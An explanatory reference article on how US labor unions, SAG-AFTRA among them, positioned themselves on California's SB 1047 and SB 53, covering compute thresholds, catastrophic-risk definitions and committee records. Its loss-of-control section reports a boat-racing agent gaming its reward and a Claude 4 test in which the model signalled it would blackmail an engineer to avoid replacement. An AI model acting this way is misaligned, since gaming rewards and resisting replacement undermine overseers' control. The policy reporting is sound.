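# Labor unions and frontier AI safety legislation

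## What unions are asked to support, and how they take positions

Frontier AI safety legislation regulates the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Most of it dates from 2024 or later. It is meant to prevent disasters, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help or an AI system that nobody can shut down. AI safety groups such as Encode, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which exist mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, campaign hardest for it. Labor unions exist to bargain over pay, hours and job security, and they took up AI largely because employers had begun to use it. Some unions have still backed frontier bills, beginning with California's SB 1047, which the performers' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed in 2024. Unions and safety groups may share aims, or they may only find the same bills useful for a time. To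 judge which, readers need to know what the bills do and how unions decide what to back.

### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do tasks they weren't specifically built for, such as writing software or answering legal questions. A company needs to know whether a law applies before it starts work on a model, so lawmakers usually define frontier models by training compute rather than capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

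Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older data center chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach California's threshold. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI identified Grok-3, from the company xAI, as the first model above the threshold, in February 2025. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that trend holds, a threshold meant for a handful of models will cover hundreds unless legislators change it.

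The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. According to Heim and Koessler, a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and the firm that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small companies the paperwork, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, reached much the same view.

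Unions know this sort of rule from labor law. The same report points out that businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue fall below a coverage threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act, and that federal safety rules excuse employers with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. The ten-employee cutoff is used because an inspector can check it, not because workplaces become dangerous at eleven employees.

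A newer weakness of compute as a measure of capability is that developers can add capability after training by letting a model reason for longer, try a problem many times or use software tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design and perhaps 10^24 in another that makes up the difference when the model runs. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but it does not count the computing used to run the model.

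### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

SB 53 also has the definition of catastrophic risk that matters most for the American cases. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
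- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition omits job losses, so a model whose only harm was putting a hundred thousand people out of work would fall outside it.

The last item on the list is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and nobody can reliably stop or correct it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar definition, and adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, gives California legislators two examples. In the first, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, developed a program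 to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle a harbor, ramming other boats and catching fire, because that earned more points than winning the race. In the second, researchers testing Anthropic's Claude 4 let the model learn that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. Both episodes took place in research settings and hurt no one, but they show legislators how a system can follow its training and still do what nobody wanted.

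The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for a harmful loss of control. A system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it with enough access and permissions to do harm. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, where the system works against oversight, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own control weakens. The distinction matters when a union leader talks about losing control, because the passive kind is quite close to an ordinary grievance about a manager who signs whatever the software recommends. Safety groups usually mean the active kind, and SB 53's language on evasion concerns the active kind too.

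Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss of control scenarios only weakly plausible, but treats that finding as grounds for continued monitoring. The Singapore document expresses more concern, citing evidence that current systems already use limited abilities to undermine control in some scenarios. A union that supports a frontier bill is therefore taking a side on a question specialists have not settled, or at least taking a precaution.

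### Two kinds of bill

A frontier safety bill gives developers of frontier models duties meant to prevent catastrophic harm to the public. SB 53, the standard example, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state.

Workplace AI bills put duties on employers to protect workers. California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). As it stood in April, the bill would also have let workers see the data such a system held on them and required employers to give written notice after using one, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026).

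Bills on workplace AI and bills on frontier AI safety overlap little. SB 53 places duties on companies that train frontier models, even before any employer has bought the model. It places none on a warehouse that fires people based on a productivity program's output, however badly the program works. The main overlap is that SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a danger, and unions have long worked on whistleblower protection. A union can support both kinds of bill without contradiction, but they compete for its lobbyists' time.

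### Who speaks for labor

A single union organizes workers in a trade, an industry or a group of employers, bargains for them and is funded by their dues. Some are very large. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) reported that it has 1.875 million members and that more than 3,000 delegates debated its resolutions at a convention in July. When a single union takes a position on a bill, it has to satisfy its members, who mostly do similar work.

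Unions also join federations to act together. A state federation, such as the California Federation of Labor Unions, deals mainly with the state legislature. The AFL-CIO is the U.S. national federation above it. Its British counterpart, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), has drafted its own AI bill.

In June the AFL-CIO (2026) reported having 65 unions and 15 million workers, up from 57 unions in 2022. The growth includes the 2 million members of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). That total looks high. *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* (McNicholas, Poydock and Shierholz, 2026) counts 16.5 million American workers with union representation of any kind, which would leave very few for the unions outside the AFL-CIO. Boston DSA's *Is the Labor Movement Growing or Shrinking?*, a polemic against the federation's leaders from a local socialist group, argues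 that the total includes "associate members" and would be around 10 million without them. By either count the AFL-CIO is by far the country's largest labor body, which gives its position on a bill more weight.

The AFL-CIO's support is also hard to get because its affiliates have different interests in AI. The building trades, which represent electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and laborers, get work from the AI boom because their members build the data centers where companies train and run models. Other affiliates represent nurses, clerks and writers, who see the same boom as a plan to replace them. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026, delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Leaders at the same convention made clear that they did not support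 a halt to data center construction. All the affiliates could support the resolution, but they would find it harder to agree on a bill that costs some of them money and saves others' jobs.

A federation that picks a side in such a dispute risks losing affiliates and the money they contribute. SEIU left in 2005, though it later came back. If a bill offers some unions a modest gain and threatens others with a real loss, the safest course for the federation is to say nothing and let each affiliate speak for itself. This is a likely response to a frontier safety bill, because few unions would count it among their first concerns and the building trades may suspect that rules on developers will slow construction. Silence is therefore weak evidence of a federation's views. Its affiliates may have agreed not to fight over the bill, or its staff may not have had time for a technical subject.

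### What a position costs

Sponsoring a bill demands more of a union than any other form of support. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes a bill and campaigns for it, while the legislator who carries it is the author. Sponsors help write the text, find witnesses, negotiate amendments and count votes until the session ends. This takes months of staff time and uses up favors with legislators, who will not do everything a union asks in one year. A union that sponsors an AI bill has therefore probably put off something else its members wanted.

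Lobbying for somebody else's bill takes fewer resources, but it still requires staff and makes enemies. Unions tend to spend this effort on bills that affect their own members' jobs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, the Teamsters backed a Massachusetts bill to keep a human safety operator in every self-driving vehicle, and the Oregon Nurses Association supported one that stops AI from using the title "nurse". In 2025 the AFL-CIO set up a task force to write model bills on AI in the workplace for legislators in any state to use.

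Registered support is a formal position in favor of a bill. An organization submits a letter signed by someone with the authority to do so, and a legislative committee then lists the organization in its analysis of the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists three sponsors, none of them a union, and more than fifty supporters in alphabetical order, including Encode under three different names. The list does not distinguish organizations that worked on the bill all year from those that only sent a one-page letter. The committee's staff also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments, so some listed supporters may have endorsed an earlier, stronger version of the bill.

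A late letter requires even less of a union. Once the legislature has voted, a union that writes to the governor no longer has to bargain over amendments or make concessions of its own, although a well-known signature can still draw attention and annoy the bill's opponents. Joint letters spread that risk, leaving each signatory with less to answer for. In the Economic Policy Institute's *40 Organizations* (2026), the AFL-CIO, SEIU, the Writers Guild of America West and other unions were among forty signatories calling on Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. They wrote about discrimination, privacy and the economic stability of working families. A union that stays silent loses no support among its members, though an ally who expected help may hold it against the union.

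### Five signs

Two groups share aims when they want the same outcome for reasons each would keep if the other left. They have only a tactical overlap when they support the same measure for different ends and would stop cooperating if the measure or its drawbacks changed. The two cases look identical to an outsider on the day of a vote. The five signs below are this reference's own way of telling them apart. No union has agreed to them, and someone else might reasonably choose others.

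1. The reasons the union itself gives. A union that wants developers to prevent loss of control because the public is in danger stands nearer to the safety groups than one that wants leverage over an employer. Reasons are cheap to state, however, and an ally may have supplied the wording.

2. The effort it spends. A year of sponsorship is better evidence of conviction than a name on a list, and a letter after the final vote is worth less than either.

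3. What it asks for or gains in the text. If a bill gives a union's members new protections, or its officers seats on a public body, the union has a reason to support it whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. Support with no such gain is harder to explain as a bargain.

4. Whether safety groups back labor's bills in return. Help that runs in one direction suggests that one side is borrowing the other's good name. Some allowance is fair here, since a small group with a narrow mission may stay out of employment law for reasons that have nothing to do with unions.

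5. Whether support holds when it costs members something. This one carries the most weight, because partners with different ends part when the costs change. It is also the hardest to observe, since a measure has to threaten somebody's work before anyone can look for it.

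## California's SB 1047 and the SAG-AFTRA endorsement, 2024

SB 1047 was the first frontier safety bill to attract union support. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, a group mainly worried about the market power of the largest technology companies. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, SAG-AFTRA endorsed it in the weeks that followed, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

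### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation. In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047* (2024) that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed to qualify.

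The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

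Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. The shutdown duty covered only training and copies that the developer controlled, so a company that released its model publicly did not need to be able to shut down other people's copies, though many open-source developers feared that it would.

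Before releasing a model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own in a way that made a critical harm more likely. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

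The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

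The bill SAG-AFTRA endorsed in September 2024 was milder than the one before the Senate in April. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a March version that required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly privacy committee agreed and removed the pre-training determination in June, but made outside audits mandatory. By late August, legislators had also removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and had replaced the June draft's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". Some of the last changes addressed complaints from Anthropic, which then wrote that the bill's benefits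 likely outweighed its costs, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024).

### What was in it for workers

None of these duties concerned hiring, pay or dismissal. SB 1047 would not have prohibited a studio from replacing every actor in a film with software. The provisions closest to unions' usual concerns were the whistleblower rules and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

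Under the whistleblower rules, developers and their contractors could not stop employees from taking a concern to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's workplace laws, or punish them for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee who reported a dangerous model had protection even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, open it to contractors' staff, and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

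The bill's whistleblower protections expanded as it went through the legislature. The Senate committee's summary in April mentions only disclosures to the attorney general. In June Wiener promised to expand the protections, and the final text also includes disclosures to the Labor Commissioner and duties toward contractors' staff. Two former OpenAI employees who had spoken out about the company, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, supported the bill. The people most likely to use these protections were engineers and safety testers at AI companies. Few of them belong to a union, and hardly any belong to SAG-AFTRA.

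CalCompute was meant to give researchers, startups and community groups access to computing they could not afford. Economic Security California Action wanted it because Amazon, Google and Microsoft control much of the cloud computing and many of the large models that everyone else needs. The bill's final text called for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, including "representatives of impacted workforce labor organizations". It also required the consortium to recommend ways to prioritize the existing public sector workforce. Neither committee's summary mentions these clauses, so legislators probably added them between June and late August.

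The papers do not identify who asked for the labor clauses. SEIU California is a reasonable guess, since many of its members work for state and local government and it was already a registered supporter in June. If the clauses were a reward, they were a modest one. They would have given unions a say in a public computing project, but the consortium would only have written a plan, and only if the legislature funded it in a later budget. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's rules for developers. It reserved seats for open-source developers, the AI industry, academics, and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but none for labor.

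### Unions in the committee record

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 2. Its staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported it, but their list of about forty supporters contains only one union body, the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity. Most of the others were AI safety groups, university clubs and startups.

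The bill had another Senate hearing three weeks later, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice testified for the bill. A lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a startup founder and a representative of the Future of Life Institute also spoke in support. No union representative spoke. The committee's vice chair, Scott Wilk, said of the bill, "I think a lot of this is over our heads", but said he would vote for it because he preferred to err on the side of safety. Union lobbyists, who had a session's worth of employment bills to follow, may have felt the same way about the subject.

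When the Assembly privacy committee took up the bill on June 18, its list of supporters included SEIU California but not the Iron Workers. The omission was probably a clerical error rather than a sign that the construction union was reconsidering its support for a bill disliked by the industry behind the data center boom. For instance, a letter sent to a Senate committee may never have reached the Assembly's staff. The Future of Life Institute had also dropped off the list, as had Imbue, a startup whose letter of support Wiener had praised in April. After the veto, the sponsors still counted both Imbue and the Iron Workers among their supporters.

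The sponsors listed more unions than either committee did. The Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces their statement after the veto, which lists five labor organizations, including the California Federation of Labor Unions and the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW).

| Organization | Senate Judiciary list, April 2 | Assembly privacy list, June 18 | Sponsors' statement after the veto |
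|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | Yes | No | Yes |
| SEIU | No | Yes (SEIU California) | Yes |
| SAG-AFTRA | No | No | Yes |
| UFCW | No | No | Yes |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | No | No | Yes |

The federation and the UFCW may well have sent letters over the summer, but campaigners compiled this list just after a defeat, when they had a strong incentive to be generous about whom they included.

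The two committees' papers don't give the Iron Workers' or SEIU's reasons for supporting SB 1047. Their summaries of the arguments for the bill quote Wiener, the sponsors and a coalition of AI labs and startups, but no union. SEIU may have cared about public employees and CalCompute, or about the power of technology companies in general. The Iron Workers stood to lose little, since the bill didn't affect construction. Either union could also have signed on because a friendly legislator asked. Without stated reasons, their support shows that they were willing to back a frontier safety bill publicly, but it gives little evidence of whether they shared the safety groups' fears.

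### The strike and the digital replica bills

The reasons SAG-AFTRA gave for its endorsement go back to its 2023 strike. The union represents about 160,000 actors, broadcast journalists, stunt performers, voiceover artists and others, and it belongs to the AFL-CIO. Its actors struck for 118 days, and AI was perhaps the hardest issue to settle, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The deal that ended the strike required studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of a voice or likeness) and to pay for using it.

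A union contract binds only the employers that sign it, so SAG-AFTRA went to the legislature to reach everyone else. AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before a digital replica can do work the performer would otherwise have done. It also takes into account whether the performer had a lawyer or a union when agreeing to the deal. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent to use a digital replica of a dead performer, and it removes exemptions that film and television had under the older law, as Screen Daily reported.

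These were the bills the union cared about most. When AB 2602 cleared the Senate 37 to 1 in late August, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called it "one of our top legislative priorities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association, opposed both bills, so the union was again arguing with the companies that employ its members over the terms of their work.

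SB 1047 passed the same week. SAG-AFTRA was not on the April or June list of supporters, and in September The Verge described the union as one of the latest organizations to weigh in. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 legislation tracker listed 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. The Verge found that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had supported outside its own industry.

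### The union's letter

The Verge published SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom on September 11, along with letters from the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California. The union had used X the day before to ask its members for support. Newsom had until the end of the month to decide on the bill.

SAG-AFTRA accurately described the bill's duty to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of bioweapons, both of which the bill counted as critical harms. The union said it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing pornographic deepfakes made without its members' consent and the theft of their likenesses. It told Newsom that policymakers had a duty to protect "our members and the public" and that SB 1047 was "a measured first step".

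SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about those deepfakes. The bill was aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train and at harms such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A fake video can seriously harm an actress, but not on that scale, and making one does not require such an expensive model. The union backed other bills on deepfakes. Deepfakes support the case for SB 1047 only as a precedent. Performers had seen AI companies release a technology first and deal with the victims later, and they did not want that repeated with something more dangerous. This is a fair argument for acting early, but it does not show that bioweapons or rogue models are likely, and performers have no special knowledge of either.

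NOW and Fund Her drew a similar lesson from social media. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers AI experts warn of would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. She said in an interview that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her came closer to the safety groups' central fear, warning of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late to impose safeguards. Its concern was AI acting on its own, whereas SAG-AFTRA's examples of disaster, in The Verge's account, involved people using AI to cause harm.

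On September 19, a group of organizations sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. NAVA (2024), a voice actors' association, published the letter. Performers had a more direct interest in AB 2013 because they want to know whether companies have trained on their recordings. That made the bill easy for them to support, and asking for both at once took little extra effort.

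### What individual members signed

On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians released an open letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Mark Ruffalo were among them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The signatories thanked Newsom for signing bills that protected artists, said this one was "about protecting everyone", and reminded him that they had voted for him.

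SAG-AFTRA did not write the celebrities' letter, which people often confuse with the union's own. An anonymous person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories wrote it. The letter also reflects more than the views of organized performers, since J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Ava DuVernay signed it, and they produce films and television, so they often hire actors. A letter they could happily sign was unlikely to be about working conditions.

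SAG-AFTRA president Fran Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland, secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher and 12 members of the national board signed the celebrity letter. The Verge took this as a sign that the union's support was more than an alliance of convenience with other critics of Big Tech. The signatures do suggest that SAG-AFTRA's leaders were comfortable with the position and willing to repeat it in public, but they don't amount to a vote by the board, let alone by the union's 160,000 members.

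In their individual statements, members gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Sean Astin, a board member, sent Newsom his own detailed letter, arguing that SB 1047 was the only bill aimed at the largest models and the computer clusters behind them. Jason Winston George, another board member who had helped negotiate the 2023 contract, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine". Comedian Adam Conover supported the bill but dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". He thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them. At least 11 members posted in favor of the bill before the open letter came out.

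### Was the endorsement cheap?

A skeptic can say that SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 when doing so carried the least risk, as a courtesy to allies and a way to attack Big Tech. The union sent its letter after the legislature had passed both SB 1047 and the union's own replica bills. SB 1047 threatened no performer's job, and loud opponents such as OpenAI and Meta were not the studios that the union bargains with every few years.

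When The Verge published the letter, AB 2602 was still on Newsom's desk. He signed both replica bills on September 17 at the union's headquarters, and KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024) quotes Drescher calling it "a momentous day". So the union first pressed him on a bill he had doubts about while it was waiting for him to sign bills it badly wanted. This was a risk, though probably a small one, since few governors would punish Hollywood's best-known union for one polite letter.

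The union's leaders also kept supporting SB 1047 after the signing ceremony for the replica bills. They signed the open letter a week later, though they could have stopped on September 18 if their support had only been something to trade for those bills. They still had some business with the governor, however. Around the same date, SAG-AFTRA joined a letter asking him to sign AB 2013, according to the Transparency Coalition (2024), which campaigns for openness about training data.

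Defenders of the endorsement can add that performers gained nothing from SB 1047, which is nearly true of the bill's text. SAG-AFTRA might have claimed a place in the CalCompute cloud computing consortium, but an actors' union seems unlikely to lobby for one.

However, unions can benefit from a bill that contains no provisions for their members. Some celebrities suspected that Newsom "has played them", the same anonymous contact said, by signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that a veto of SB 1047 would hurt less. If they were right, the pressure over SB 1047 made the replica bills more useful to Newsom as a consolation, and the union benefited from asking for more than it got. Nothing suggests that SAG-AFTRA planned this. A more ordinary benefit is that once a state has regulated the largest AI developers, it will find it easier to do so again, perhaps over training data or likenesses.

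The endorsement looks to me like a sincere position that the union gave up little to hold. Its stated reasons included harm to the public, which it did not need to mention if it only wanted to help its members. Its effort was small next to the work it put into the replica bills. The supporters also shared an aim, oversight of large technology companies, that did not depend on beliefs about catastrophe, such as whether an AI system might one day escape its developer's control. Fisher wanted guardrails on Big Tech, Nunes wanted Big Tech held accountable, and after the veto Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, presented the bill's defeat as a setback for oversight of "massive corporations". Nobody learned in 2024 whether the union would have kept supporting SB 1047 if the bill had put its members' work at risk.

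### The veto

Newsom had been unusually open about his indecision. He told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of bills like SB 1047 depended on "who the last person on the call was", which helps to explain why both sides spent September recruiting famous supporters. At a technology conference in mid-September, he sounded closer to a veto. "I can't solve for everything," he said. He said he felt a responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI, but he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers and about California's lead in the industry.

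Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict rules to large models even when they did trivial tasks, without considering whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wanted regulation based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

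The objection about size is serious because compute is an imperfect measure of danger. It is a weaker reason for a veto, since a bill that covers some dangerous models is no worse for leaving out others, unless people become less careful as a result. Supporters could also point out that the bill let a state agency adjust the compute threshold, although the $100 million floor would still have excluded cheaper models, however capable.

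Newsom's complaint about use is the more interesting one for unions, because workplace AI bills regulate how software is used, whatever it cost to train. So while he rejected the bill the safety groups wanted, his reasoning gave labor an opening for its own bills, without committing him to sign them.

Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt, two of the coalition's celebrities, criticized the decision in a Time article, *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*. Writing as individuals, they argued that AI safety was no longer science fiction. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto led to SB 53 the following year.

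### SAG-AFTRA's agenda since the veto

Since 2024, the union's main AI work has dealt more directly with its members' own interests. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA announced that it was sponsoring AB 412, a California bill that would make AI developers tell copyright owners how they had obtained the owners' work and used it for training. Owners could sue a developer that failed to answer. As a sponsor, SAG-AFTRA took on far more for AB 412 than it had for SB 1047, because an actor, singer or writer who learns that a company trained on their work can bargain over that use.

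In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 683, another law protecting performers' likenesses, and the union praised him for it, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported. In Washington SAG-AFTRA has campaigned for the NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 that would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Like the California laws, a national right matters to the union because replicas can take actors' jobs, and those made in other states can do so just as easily.

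Sean Astin, the union president who joined Crabtree-Ireland in welcoming SB 683, had written to Newsom on his own behalf a year earlier to defend SB 1047.

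## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025

Scott Wiener followed the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53 in early 2025. The version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 8 protected employees who warned of catastrophic risks and revived CalCompute, SB 1047's public computing cluster, but put no safety testing or disclosure duties on AI developers. The employee protections and CalCompute were the parts of SB 1047 closest to ordinary union concerns, yet the committee's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists no unions among the bill's sixteen supporters.

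Wiener added the rest of the bill in July, after Newsom's expert group had published its final report. The additions included disclosure duties based on the report. He told legislators that SB 53 was about transparency, while SB 1047 had been about safety testing and liability. In the first week of September he accepted amendments that weakened the bill in a dozen places. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

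### What developers must do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers," which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it uses outside evaluators. It also covers how the company protects its model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The state sets no standard for any of this, so a company can comply with a weak framework, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow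 the framework it published.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller company's report is a short document with the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

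Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include loss of control that kills or injures someone and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The July text would have required companies to report the theft even if nobody was hurt.

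The definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It excludes dangerous information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that just qualifies as large. SB 1047 would have allowed $10 million for a first serious violation involving the cheapest model it covered. The California Chamber of Commerce still thought $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get 60 days to correct mistakes.

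### When the unions joined

The committee papers and hearing transcripts show roughly when each labor organization came out for the bill.

| Organization | April 8 | July 16 | September 9 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| District Council of Iron Workers | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| SEIU California | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Spoke in support, not listed | Listed |
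| SAG-AFTRA | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Not listed | Listed on September 11 |

The July entries come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A Senate floor analysis had listed the federation by September 9. Two days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the same three labor bodies.

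None of them gave much explanation. At the July hearing, Ivan Fernandez, speaking for the federation, gave his name, his organization and the words "in support". The rules allowed little more, because each side had two witnesses with two minutes each. The bill's supporters chose a software entrepreneur and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors. In summarizing the arguments for the bill, committee staff quoted a coalition letter from the sponsors in July and Anthropic's letter in September.

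The campaign also left unions out of its publicity. In July Encode AI (2025), another sponsor, issued a press release with endorsements from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a startup founder and several advocates. After the vote, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, collected statements from professors, entrepreneurs and a foundation. Perhaps no union offered a quotation, but it is just as likely that the campaign did not look for one. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly out of concern for the industry, and a startup founder's support would reassure him more than a union president's.

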